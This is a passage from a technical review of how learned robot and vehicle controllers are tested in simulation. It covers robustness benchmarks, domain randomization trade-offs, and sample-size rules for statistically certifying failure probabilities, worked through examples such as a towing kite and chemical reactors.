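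Splitting can also overlook failures. Norden and colleagues write that the number of samples and the quality of the random walk limit which kinds of failure it finds. If one kind of near miss is rare at an early level, all its copies may be discarded before any of them leads to a failure, and small random changes may never reach that kind again. Arief and colleagues know of no proof that splitting is efficient when the random walk is imperfect. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, already use similar techniques but named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

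A search that finds failures is useful even if its estimate of the failure probability can't be trusted. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two learned search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain Monte Carlo testing found none. Like the results of falsification (the directed search for failing cases), these results prove that failures exist but don't show how often they occur.

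To check an estimated failure probability, a tester can compare the method with plain sampling at a less extreme threshold, as O'Kelly and colleagues did, and repeat the search from several random starting points. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since every search may miss the same region. Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a classifier on a first batch of rollouts to mark out a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. The guarantee that it contains every failure assumes that making a failing case more extreme in any input never turns it into a success. This is plausible if the inputs are the braking forces of a car in front, but may not hold if they are the weights of a neural network that drives the other cars.

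## What have such tests shown about learned controllers?

Researchers have mostly used simulation tests to compare training methods. They train a policy with each method, freeze it, and run it on systems whose parameters, disturbances or starting states differ from those in training. Scores usually fall as the test system differs more from the training system. Researchers agree less on how much special training for robustness helps.

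### Fixed, random and extreme ranges

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) was an early systematic comparison. It used six simulated tasks, including the cart-pole, a car that must climb a hill, and two walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each task has three versions. The fixed version uses default parameters, the random version draws two or three parameters uniformly from intervals around the defaults, and the extreme version draws every parameter from just outside those intervals. For example, HalfCheetah's motor power is 0.9 in the fixed version, 0.7 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 in the extreme version.

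Packer and colleagues trained on each version and tested on each, with 1,000 rollouts per test and five repetitions of the whole study. They reported the success rate, which is the percentage of rollouts that reach a goal such as walking 20 metres. A2C and PPO are general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms. EPOpt builds on either of them but, after an initial phase, learns only from the worst 10% of each batch of rollouts, so it aims at a CVaR. RL² uses a network with memory that could in principle adapt to the parameters during a run. These are the average success rates over the six tasks, in percent, with feed-forward networks for all methods except RL²:

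| Method | Trained and tested on fixed version | Trained and tested on random version | Tested outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |

The last column combines three tests (fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme) as a geometric mean.

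Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalize better than the specialized ones, but in their table EPOpt with PPO has the highest score in two of the three columns. Its lead over plain PPO depends on a few tasks. Plain PPO scored zero on the fixed version of the pendulum task because it never learned to balance the pendulum. Without that task, EPOpt's lead outside the training range shrinks from 10.9 points to 2.1. Its remaining lead of 8.4 points on the random version comes almost entirely from Hopper, where the success rate was 40% with plain PPO and 81% with EPOpt, with standard deviations of 17 and 29 points across the five runs.

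Parameters far from the default do not always make a task harder. On the hill-climbing car, A2C succeeded in 80% of rollouts on the fixed version, 84% on the random version and 90% outside the training range. The default push of 0.001 is near the bottom of the random range, which runs from 0.0005 to 0.005, so most of the other cars had a stronger engine.

### Learned and model-based controllers

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) tested four learned cart-pole controllers with that suite. She kept the cart's parameters fixed and disturbed the controllers' pushes, the measurements or the pole, increasing the disturbances until the controllers failed. Two controllers were trained with plain algorithms, PPO and SAC. The other two were trained with RARL, which uses an adversary that pushes the system during training, and RAP,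 which uses several. She reported the mean score of 25 rollouts from a single initial state. PPO often matched or beat the adversarially trained controllers, and was the most robust to a sudden, lasting disturbance.

SAC's results show that averaging a score per step can favor a controller that fails early. Under strong disturbances, SAC sometimes scored higher than the other controllers because it dropped the pole sooner. Glossop divided each rollout's total by its number of steps, so the time after the fall did not count. Suppose one controller keeps the pole up for 250 steps at a cost of 2 per step, and another drops it after 20 steps at a cost of 1.5 per step. The second controller scores better on the per-step average.

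RealAIGym, a robot benchmark hosted by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, compares learned controllers with model-based ones. Its acrobot is a double pendulum with a single motor at the middle joint, and the controller has ten seconds to swing it up from hanging down and keep it upright. To test how well a controller tolerates errors in the model, DFKI varies each parameter separately in 21 steps and counts the successful swing-ups. Five other tests cover noise in the velocity measurements, noise in the motor torque, slow motor response, time delay and random pushes. The overall score is the mean of the six success rates.

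| Controller | Type | Model errors (%) | Time delay (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History SAC | learned | 58.1 | 90.5 | 0.751 |
| AR-EAPO | learned | 67.6 | 76.2 | 0.727 |
| Evolsac | learned | 64.8 | 47.6 | 0.687 |
| TVLQR | model-based | 48.1 | 23.8 | 0.607 |
| iLQR MPC | model-based | 6.7 | 4.8 | 0.343 |
| MC-PILCO | learned, using a learned model | 9.0 | 4.8 | 0.241 |
| iLQR with Riccati gains | model-based | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.138 |

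The three best controllers are learned, but so is the second worst. TVLQR and the lowest-ranked controller both follow a preplanned trajectory and differ mainly in how they correct deviations from it, yet TVLQR tolerates ten times as many model errors. A controller's design therefore matters at least as much as whether it is learned. Users submit their own controllers, so the scores also reflect how much work each user put in.

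All the percentages for model errors are multiples of 1/210, which suggests ten parameters with 21 values each. The last controller's 4.8% would then mean ten successes out of 210, or one per parameter. A controller that works only at the nominal values would get exactly this score if each parameter's 21 values include the nominal one.

### What one-at-a-time variation misses

Suppose that the motor in the worked example has an uncertain strength b between 0.8 and 1.2, so that

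x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

With the rule u = −0.9x, each step multiplies the state by a − 0.9b. The expected cost never exceeds 50.3 when the tester varies only a, with b fixed at 1, or 2.11 when the tester varies only b, with a fixed at its midpoint of 1.445. The controller is stable at every setting in both tests. But with a = 1.89 and b = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.17 and the state grows without limit. If a and b are independent and uniform over their ranges, 4.5% of machines are unstable.

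The problem gets worse with more parameters. Consider tests at both ends of each parameter's range, with the other parameters at nominal. If the good set is convex, a controller that passes all of these tests also works everywhere in the convex hull of the test points. With d parameters, this region fills only 1/d! of the box of possible values, which is half the box for two parameters and about one part in 3.6 million for ten. The controller may well work in the rest of the box, but these tests don't show that it does.

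Varying one parameter at a time is still an efficient way to find out which parameter matters most. Ten parameters with 21 values each take only 210 simulations. Drawing parameters jointly at random, as in Packer and colleagues' random version, can reveal harmful combinations without a grid, but the average result does not identify the parameter responsible.

### Mean and worst case on the same grid

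Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) used five methods to train policies for five simulated robots in *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, with ten training runs per method. They tested the policy from each run with five rollouts at every point on a regular grid of three parameters. For Hopper, these are friction and the masses of the torso and thigh.

The baseline, TD3, trains only at nominal parameters. Domain randomization (DR) trains on parameters drawn uniformly from the whole range. M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP each train against an adversary, which searches for the worst parameters in M2TD3, applies forces to the robot in RARL, and interferes with the policy's commands in NR-MDP. Each column is scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, so scores are comparable within a column but not between the two columns.

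| Method | Mean over the grid | Worst grid point |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, nominal only | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization has the best mean, and M2TD3 has the best worst case. RARL does better than plain training at the worst grid point but worse on average, so whether it seems to help depends on the statistic. This may be partly because RARL's adversary applies forces, while the test changes masses and friction. Zouitine and colleagues also warn that the results varied so much between training runs that many of the differences are not statistically conclusive.

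The test ranges favour methods that train on them. The four-legged Ant's torso has a nominal mass of 0.33, but the test range runs from 0.1 to 3.0. About 92% of that range is heavier than nominal, and its midpoint is nearly five times the nominal mass. A policy trained only at the nominal mass is therefore at a large disadvantage.

### Small, large and combined changes

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects more than sixty tasks in which a tester can disturb the observations, the actions or the robot itself. In its experiments, current algorithms often fell short on challenging tasks even when only one of these was disturbed. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes RRLS and Robust Gymnasium as promising but still young, with few users so far.

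Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *RobustRLlib*. Their main test covered 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms. Some learned by interacting with a simulator, and the others learned from a fixed set of recorded data. Each of the test's 220 settings changed one factor, such as gravity, body shape, friction or motor strength. For the walking and running robots, they changed gravity, body shape and motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in both directions. In each setting, they ran 20 rollouts for each of five training runs and reported the mean score, where 100 usually means the performance of an expert policy or a similar reference.

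The robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the smallest changes and by 5.1 points at the largest, while the scores of both groups fell. Part of the lead comes from the algorithms underneath. When Chen and colleagues compared each robust method only with the standard algorithm it builds on, the gain was smaller:

| Group of robust methods | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Gain over its own base algorithm |
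|---|---|---|
| Changing the simulated system in training (including domain randomization) | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Changing the learning rule, with a simulator | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Learning from recorded data with a generative model of the system | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last gain runs from −0.3 to 4.9, so the gain might be zero. The gain in the middle row includes two methods that had about 5 million training steps, while the PPO they build on had 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original study of those methods had used it, but the longer training may explain some of the gain.

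They also tested the strongest policy of each kind under several changes at once. For Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its commands and delayed its actions by one or two steps. The delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds. In a second task, where a robot arm had to push an object, moving the goal cut the score by about a quarter. In both tasks, all the changes together lowered scores more than any single change did, to less than half their nominal values. This confirms that testing one factor at a time underestimates the loss under such conditions, although the combined loss may just be the sum of the separate losses.

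### What domain randomization buys and costs

A small change to the worked example makes the trade-off exact. Let the cost include the controller's effort, so that a rollout costs the sum of x² + u². With the rule u = −kx, the cost averaged over initial states is

(1 + k²)/(1 − (a − k)²)

A larger gain k takes more effort but can control machines with a larger a. Suppose training finds the gain with the lowest expected cost for the machines used in training. We can compare a controller trained only at a = 1.445 with one trained on the full range from 1.0 to 1.89 and one trained on a range twice as wide, from 0.555 to 2.335.

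| Training range | Gain k | Cost at a = 1.445 | Mean cost, a from 1.0 to 1.89 | Cost at a = 1.89 | Stable up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 1.03 | 2.49 | 3.06 | 7.87 | a = 2.03 |
| 1.0 to 1.89 | 1.17 | 2.56 | 2.87 | 4.95 | a = 2.17 |
| 0.555 to 2.335 | 1.41 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.88 | a = 2.41 |

Randomizing over the correct range raises the nominal cost by 3% but lowers the mean cost over the actual machines by 6% and the cost of the worst machine by 37%. With the range twice as wide, the nominal cost rises by 21% and the mean is worse than without randomization, although the cost of the worst machine falls further. Both randomized controllers also work on machines somewhat outside the range of those in service, but each becomes unstable at some point beyond it.

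Real training doesn't always find the best policy, so randomization can reduce performance at the nominal parameters by more or less than in this example. Packer and colleagues found that policies trained on random parameters sometimes did better at the default parameters than policies trained only on those defaults, apparently because the variation stabilized training. In videos of HalfCheetah, they also saw that policies trained on wider ranges tended to take shorter, stiffer steps, which made the robot slower but harder to trip.

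Randomization can also help outside the training range. In the same study, Chen and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with SAC as the base algorithm, randomizing gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%. The test included motors weakened by 20%, sudden pushes, and delays that were absent from training. The policy scored best among the simulator-trained policies for changes to the robot's dynamics and for delayed actions. Some of its lead may come from SAC, since algorithms of this type generally did better on the walking and running robots.

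A policy trained with randomized parameters can have a high success rate and still violate limits that were not part of its training. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated Franka robot arm to open a drawer, then tested it under 14 conditions, each of which moved one parameter outside the training range while the rest varied within it. Policies trained by domain randomization and by a method called SPiDR both had a 99.6% success rate. SPiDR also limits how hard the arm pushes against the ends of its joints' range. The domain-randomized policy was trained without this constraint, and none of its rollouts stayed within the limit, compared with 84% of SPiDR's.

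### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Packer and colleagues call PPO and A2C "vanilla" even when they train on random parameters, a practice other researchers call domain randomization. Zouitine and colleagues use "standard" training to mean training at nominal parameters. Packer and colleagues say that plain training on varied systems often beats specialized methods, which is consistent with Zouitine and colleagues' finding that domain randomization has the best mean score.

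The range of parameter changes tested also affects how well a method appears to work. Zouitine and colleagues test domain randomization on the same range used to train it. Chen and colleagues train the walking and running robots on changes of up to 10% and test them on changes of up to 40%. The robust methods in Chen and colleagues' study have a smaller advantage at large changes, so testing only small changes would make robust training look better.

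Tuning can determine the result of a comparison before any parameter changes. EPOpt with A2C scored 2.5% in Packer and colleagues' fixed version, so its poor results on other versions mainly show that it failed to learn the tasks, even though they tried 183 combinations of settings for each training environment across all the algorithms. A fairer test of robustness could compare only methods that reach similar scores at nominal parameters, or report how much of its nominal score each method keeps. The second measure can make a policy that was poor to begin with look robust.

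Finally, most of these studies report only means, including Glossop, the main comparison of Chen and colleagues, and Packer and colleagues and DFKI, whose success rates are also means. Only Zouitine and colleagues also report the result at the worst grid point. Packer and colleagues report standard deviations across training runs, which don't measure how much a single policy's performance varies across machines.

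### Changed starting positions and scenes

Glossop and DFKI each used one fixed initial state, and the settings that Chen and colleagues list do not include changes to the initial state. But learned policies can be sensitive to it. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested networks that choose actions by estimating each action's future reward. On a common benchmark task, the networks made poor decisions in states that differed only slightly from those they normally visited, even though nobody had searched for difficult states.

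The largest recent tests of initial states involve robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The standard LIBERO benchmark tests these models on simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven aspects of the same tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, sensor noise and the layout of the objects.

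Many policies do almost perfectly on the original tasks. One example is OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA. It succeeds in 75.8% of cases under sensor noise. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this as a loss of 20.4 points, which implies a success rate of about 96% without any changes. Fei and colleagues measured its success rate at 69.6% over all seven kinds of change, but only 31.9% with a changed starting position.

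Later policies show much less of this weakness. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents MCF-Proto, which expresses its motions relative to the scene it currently observes instead of in fixed coordinates. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded in 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the changed ones. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the seven kinds of change.

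| Policy | Arm's starting position | Wording of the instruction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 3.5 | 23.0 | 34.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 31.9 | 79.5 | 93.3 |
| MCF-Proto | 66.0 | 80.1 | 93.3 |
| ΔWAM | 96.2 | 91.2 | 94.1 |

The last three policies score almost the same when only the background changes, but their scores differ by up to 64 points when the arm starts in a different position. The figures for the two newest policies come from their own developers. ΔWAM's figures come from a single trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

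Even the overall score depends on the averaging method. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives OpenVLA-OFT 71.4% instead of 69.6%. The higher figure is the plain average of the seven categories in Fei and colleagues' results, while the lower one presumably counts every task equally. This 1.8-point difference is almost as large as ΔWAM's 2.1-point lead over its strongest competitor. Neither weighting reflects how often a robot would encounter each kind of change in a real home.

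To save time, *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tests each policy on a 15% sample of the benchmark, with one rollout on each of 1,506 tasks. At a success rate of 85%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. All policies face the same tasks, so they can be compared task by task. With one underlying model, the new training method solved 71 tasks with a changed camera that the baseline failed, while the baseline solved 9 that the new method failed. This difference is far too large to be chance. With another model, the corresponding counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of an improvement.

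Chen and colleagues examined how performance declines as a change in conditions grows. They fine-tuned π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two simulated arms. They scored the model on how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not on whether they inserted the battery. The model kept 95% of its nominal performance at the largest change in gravity, but only 33% with the strongest blurring of the camera images.

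## What can a finite set of simulations certify?

Suppose a controller completes 299 simulated runs without a failure. It may still fail on the 300th, but the clean runs rule out high failure rates, because a controller that fails in a tenth of all cases would almost never complete 299 runs without failing. A certificate makes this kind of inference exact by giving an upper limit on the probability of failure and a confidence level for that limit.

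### Runs without a failure

Let p be the probability that a new draw of parameters, initial state and disturbances makes the controller fail. The chance that N independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)^N. If p is larger than some level ε, this chance is less than (1 − ε)^N. The tester therefore chooses N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

A controller with a failure probability above ε then has at most a probability δ of passing. Solving for N gives

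N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε))

which is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the tester needs 299 clean runs, and with ε = 0.1%, 2,995. As a rule of thumb, N clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/N. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison. At ε = 1%, going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence raises N from 299 to only 1,375.

Estimating the failure rate takes far more runs than applying the zero-failure rule. To estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(2/δ)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. Part of this is due to the looseness of the inequality, since the normal approximation needs at most 9,604. The rest are needed because the estimate must be accurate for every possible controller, including one that fails half the time, where the results vary most. The zero-failure rule only shows that p is below ε,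 and only if no run fails. The difference grows as the requirement gets stricter, because N grows as 1/ε for the zero-failure rule and as 1/ε² for Hoeffding. At a tenth of a percentage point, the zero-failure rule needs 2,995 runs and Hoeffding needs over 1.8 million.

### What ε and δ mean

The violation probability ε refers to one new draw from the test distribution, and the test determines what counts as a draw. If each run is a one-minute flight, ε = 2% permits an average of 1.2 minutes with a violation per hour, provided every minute resembles a new draw.

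The confidence 1 − δ refers to the test procedure. If many testers each ran the test on a controller whose failure probability is above ε, on average at most a fraction δ of them would certify it. But δ is not the probability that a certified controller is bad, which also depends on how many of the submitted controllers are bad. Suppose 10% of the controllers submitted for testing never fail, and the other 90% fail in just over 1% of cases. If each is run 299 times, all the good ones pass and so do about 5% of the bad ones, so about 31% of the certified controllers are bad.

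The certificate also doesn't limit how severe the failures are. If the machines in service are distributed differently from those in the test, the tester has to adjust ε for the difference, as described earlier.

### The largest observed cost

The same argument works for a cost, without defining failure in advance. The largest of 299 sampled costs lies below the 99th percentile only if all 299 do, which has a probability below 5%. So, with 95% confidence, the cost of a new draw has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the largest cost in the test. Karg and colleagues credit this result to *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, a 1997 paper by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene.

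In the worked example, the 99th percentile of the cost over parameters is 26.7. The largest of 299 sampled parameter costs is therefore at least 26.7 with 95% confidence. The median of this largest cost over repeated tests is 42, and the true maximum is 50.3. The certificate does not limit the cost for the worst 1% of parameters, so bounding the worst case requires other methods. The certificate would remain valid even if the range of a ended at 1.90 and the worst cost were infinite.

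Averaged over all possible tests, a new draw has a 1 in 300 chance of exceeding the largest of 299 earlier ones, because each of the 300 draws is equally likely to be the largest. The certified bound of 1% is three times as high because it has to hold in 95% of tests, including many in which the largest sampled cost happens to be low.

### Allowing a few bad runs

The zero-failure rule often rejects good controllers. One that fails in 0.1% of cases, ten times better than a requirement of 1%, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The tester can instead decide before the test to tolerate r − 1 failures and choose N so that

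(1 − ε)^N + N·ε·(1 − ε)^(N−1) + … ≤ δ

The left side is the probability of at most r − 1 failures in N draws when each draw fails with probability ε. It has one term for each permitted number of failures. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, this gives the following numbers.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
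| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

For costs, the tester discards the r − 1 largest values and certifies the next one as an upper limit. In the worked example, the fourth-largest of 773 costs has a median of about 35, compared with 42 for the largest of 299. Both methods give a valid upper limit for 99% of parameters with 95% confidence, but 35 is closer to the true 99th percentile of 26.7.

The tester must fix r beforehand, because choosing it after seeing the failures would let any controller pass. Alternatively, the tester can fix only N and δ, count the failures, and report the smallest ε that satisfies the inequality.

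### Why the size of the network does not matter

None of these formulas contains the number of uncertain parameters or the number of weights in the network. For a fixed controller, each independent run is like a toss of the same biased coin. The complexity of the network and the simulator affects the test only through p, the probability that a run fails.

This holds only if the controller is fixed before the tester draws the samples. A controller adapts to the samples used to design it, and it can adapt more closely if it has more adjustable numbers. Von Rohr, Neumann-Brosig and Trimpe (2021), in *Probabilistic Robust Linear Quadratic Regulators with Gaussian Processes*, first design a linear controller on sampled models of the system. Their design theorem requires more samples when there are more optimization variables, and a system with three states and three inputs has 27. They then improve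 the controller in steps that the theorem does not cover, so they validate the final version on new samples. The number of new samples required depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence.

However, the printed formula for that number omits a square that the proof needs. For an accuracy of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence, the formula gives 346 samples, but the Hoeffding inequality used in the proof requires 34,539. With 346 samples, the margin of error is ten percentage points.

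### The towing kite

Many learned controllers with certificates of this kind imitate model predictive control, which computes each command by optimizing the machine's predicted behaviour over the near future. This optimization can be too slow for a small onboard computer, while a neural network trained to reproduce its results takes only milliseconds. But the network loses the original controller's guarantees on stability and constraints unless its designers use a method that preserves them, according to *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023).

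Karg and colleagues test such networks on a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite must stay at least 100 m high but performs best close to that limit, so small errors easily lead to violations. Errors arise because the original controller considers only four combinations of wind speed and glide ratio, it works with estimated instead of true states, and the network imitates it imperfectly. To compensate, they train four networks, each on a version of the original controller that aims to stay 0, 2, 4 or 6 m above the limit.

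Each test scenario is a 60-second flight. The simulator draws the kite's starting angles, its glide ratio, the mean wind speed, the turbulence, the measurement noise and the errors in the initial state estimate. The performance indicator is the kite's greatest depth below the 100 m height limit during the flight, which is negative if the kite always stays above the limit.

To test M controllers on the same N scenarios and tolerate r − 1 violations by each, they replace δ with δ/M in the condition above. They also derive a formula that gives a sufficient N directly:

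N ≥ (1/ε)·[r − 1 + ln(M/δ) + √(2(r − 1)·ln(M/δ))]

With ε = 2%, δ = 10⁻⁶, r = 4 and M = 4, the formula gives 1,388 scenarios. This is conservative, since about 1,140 satisfy the exact condition.

| Safety margin | Flights below 100 m, of 1,388 | Fourth-worst depth below 100 m | Average thrust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 1.682 m | 227.5 kN | no |
| 2 m | 8 | 0.273 m | 226.0 kN | no |
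| 4 m | 3 | −0.316 m | 224.2 kN | yes |
| 6 m | 1 | −1.818 m | 222.2 kN | yes |

Karg and colleagues preferred the controller with the 4 m margin because it produces more thrust than the one with the 6 m margin. Its average thrust is only 1.5% lower than with no margin.

The 2 m controller violated the limit in eight flights (0.6%), few enough to certify ε = 2.4% at the same confidence. It therefore narrowly failed a strict test and may well meet the 2% requirement.

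If Karg and colleagues had allowed no violations, none of the four controllers would have passed on these scenarios. A test that allows no violations would need only 753 scenarios, but a controller that violates the limit as often as the 4 m controller did would pass it only about one time in five.

They also certified, with the same ε and δ, that the 4 m controller's average thrust over a flight has at most a 2% probability of being below 111.3 kN. This threshold is about half the controller's average of 224.2 kN over all flights. Much of the gap probably comes from the conditions rather than from controller mistakes. In their model, thrust grows with the square of the wind speed and almost with the square of the glide ratio. With the kite in the same position, thrust at the lower ends of both ranges is about half its value at the midpoints.

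The three repeat tests used the 4 m controller with different distributions for the starting angles, glide ratio and mean wind speed. All four tests, including the original, used 1,388 scenarios.

| Distribution | Flights below 100 m | Fourth-worst depth below 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (original) | 3 | −0.316 m |
| Normal | 1 | −0.739 m |
| Beta | 1 | −0.556 m |
| Pareto (long-tailed) | 3 | −0.037 m |

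The controller passed under every distribution tested, though its clearance was less than 4 cm under the Pareto distribution. This suggests that the controller is not very sensitive to the choice of distribution, although each certificate covers only the distribution it was computed for.

### Two chemical reactors

Xie and colleagues applied the same theorem, with a much smaller ε of 0.01%, to a network that controls a simulated chemical reactor directly from its measurements. They allowed no failures and set δ to 10⁻⁶. There is only one controller, but they checked two indicators and the formula counts each one, so they needed at least 145,087 runs and did 150,000.

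The first indicator is the largest violation of the limits on temperature and concentration. Every run stayed at least 2.5 units inside the nearest limit. The second indicator tests stability using a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that should shrink over time, which Xie and colleagues had also learned during training. It checks whether the function falls fast enough over every two steps, with an allowance for measurement noise. All runs met this condition, the worst one by only 0.00002. This margin is not alarming in itself, because the quantities involved become very small near the target.

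Only the start-up conditions and measurement noise vary between runs. The reactor's physical parameters stay fixed, so the certificate, despite its very small ε, does not cover a reactor with a different reaction rate. It also covers only the 80 simulated half-hour steps, although the stability theorem requires the condition to hold for all time. The reactor settles after about five hours, which makes a later failure unlikely but does not exclude it.

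In an earlier study, *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) used Hoeffding's inequality on another reactor. They designed the original controller so that it provably tolerates errors of up to 0.0051 in its commands. If the network's commands stay within this tolerance until the reactor is close to its target, the proof also applies to the network and guarantees stability and constraint satisfaction for that run. Simulations therefore only have to show how often the network stays within the tolerance.

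The learned controller succeeded in 99.87% of 34,980 runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.87 percentage points, so the true success probability is at least 99%, with 99% confidence. The check is slow because the tester must also solve the original optimization problem at every step for comparison, which takes 0.71 seconds on average. The whole procedure, including training, took about 500 hours.

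The order-statistic rule would have required far fewer runs. For the same 99% success probability and 99% confidence, 838 runs with at most two failures are enough. A network that fails 0.13% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing that test.

### When performance is itself an estimate

The certificates so far apply to a single new run. They cannot distinguish a controller that fails in 4% of runs on every robot from one that always fails on 4% of robots, a difference that matters to someone who owns one robot.

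Schnitzer and colleagues certify the share of environments in which a policy's expected performance reaches a required level B. An environment here is one draw of the physical parameters or of the task. If testers knew the expected performance in each sampled environment, they could apply the earlier rules and treat each environment as one draw. In practice, they have to estimate it from rollouts, so there are two layers of uncertainty. The procedure has four steps:

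1. Draw n environments and run m rollouts in each.
2. For each environment, compute a lower confidence bound on the expected performance that is wrong with a probability of at most β.
3. Count the environments whose lower bound is below B, and call their number k.
4. Calculate ε, the certified limit on the share of environments in which the policy falls short of B.

For infinite runs, the score must also meet the partial-run condition described earlier. For the last step, their theorem uses a number K between 0 and n − k and solves the equation

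P(at least K of the n − k other bounds are correct) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P(at most n − K failures in n draws)

where each draw on the right fails with probability ε. The left side is the part of the permitted error δ/(n + 1) that remains after allowing for incorrect bounds. The right side is the same binomial probability as in the rule for tolerating failures. It treats up to n − K environments as failures, either because their bound is below B or because their bound might be wrong. Dividing δ by n + 1 lets the tester try every K and keep the one with the smallest ε.

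This protection has a significant downside. The table assumes that β = 0.0001 and δ = 1%, as in the paper's experiments, and that every lower bound is above B.

| Environments | ε from the theorem | ε from a direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 12% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 7% | 2.3% |

The last column comes from a shorter argument, which works if the tester fixes B in advance. A lower bound exceeds B only if the policy reaches B in that environment or the bound is wrong, which has probability at most β. So if the policy falls short of B in a share ε of environments, a randomly drawn environment has a lower bound above B with probability at most 1 − ε + ε·β. The n environments are independent, so the zero-failure rule applies directly, and β = 0.0001 hardly changes the result.

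With few rollouts, the lower bounds can be far below the true performance. If all 100 rollouts in an environment succeed, the exact binomial bound on the success rate at β = 0.0001 is only 91.2%. With 1,000 successes in 1,000 rollouts, it is 99.1%. For returns between 0 and 1,000, Schnitzer and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein bound. Its last term alone subtracts 233 points with 100 rollouts and 23 points with 1,000, even if all the returns are identical.

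The certificates were tested on four simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. The slip probability is between 20% and 30% on the left bridge and between 0% and 20% on the right bridge, which is on a longer route. With 200 environments and 1,000 rollouts in each, the certificates correctly showed that the right-hand route was safer.

Two more tasks use the walking robots Cheetah and Walker, with body mass and size scaled by random factors between 0.37 and 2.7. The policy receives these factors as inputs, an advantage that a deployed controller may not have. In the last task, a robot must visit and avoid coloured zones in a prescribed order. For these three tasks, the tests ranged from 50 environments with 100 rollouts each to 200 environments with 1,000 rollouts each.

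Schnitzer and colleagues compared the certificates, averaged over ten repetitions, with reference values from ten million rollouts per task. The certified share of environments was never above the reference and was often close to it. But ten repetitions are too few to check the claimed 99% confidence. Even if a certificate were wrong 5% of the time, there would be a 60% chance that all ten were correct. The guarantee therefore depends on the proof, and the experiments mainly show that the certificates are tight enough to be useful.

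They also compared the method with their own earlier one, which builds an interval model. Such a model lists the possible transitions between a finite number of states and gives a confidence interval for the probability of each. The certificate is the policy's worst performance over all probabilities within the intervals. On the bridge task, the rollout-based certificates were consistently tighter for the same data. On a larger version of the grid, the interval model's guarantees became much weaker, because dividing the permitted error among more transitions widens each interval. The rollout-based certificates stayed about as close to the reference as before. The interval model does not need the partial-run condition, but it requires a finite system whose possible transitions are known, which excludes most robots.

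### Selection and repeated attempts

A certificate is invalid if the tester tries several controllers and counts only the one that passed. Suppose 20 controllers each fail in just over 1% of cases, so each has about a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If each gets its own random draws, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

The correction divides δ by the number of controllers tested. At ε = 1% and an overall confidence of 95%, this raises the number of clean runs each controller needs from 299 to 597 for 20 controllers and to 986 for 1,000. All the controllers can be tested on the same draws, as in the kite study, because the correction does not require their results to be independent. No correction is needed if one controller is selected using data separate from the final test. Xie and colleagues trained eight networks and picked the best one using eight additional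 trajectories, so only that network counted in the final test.

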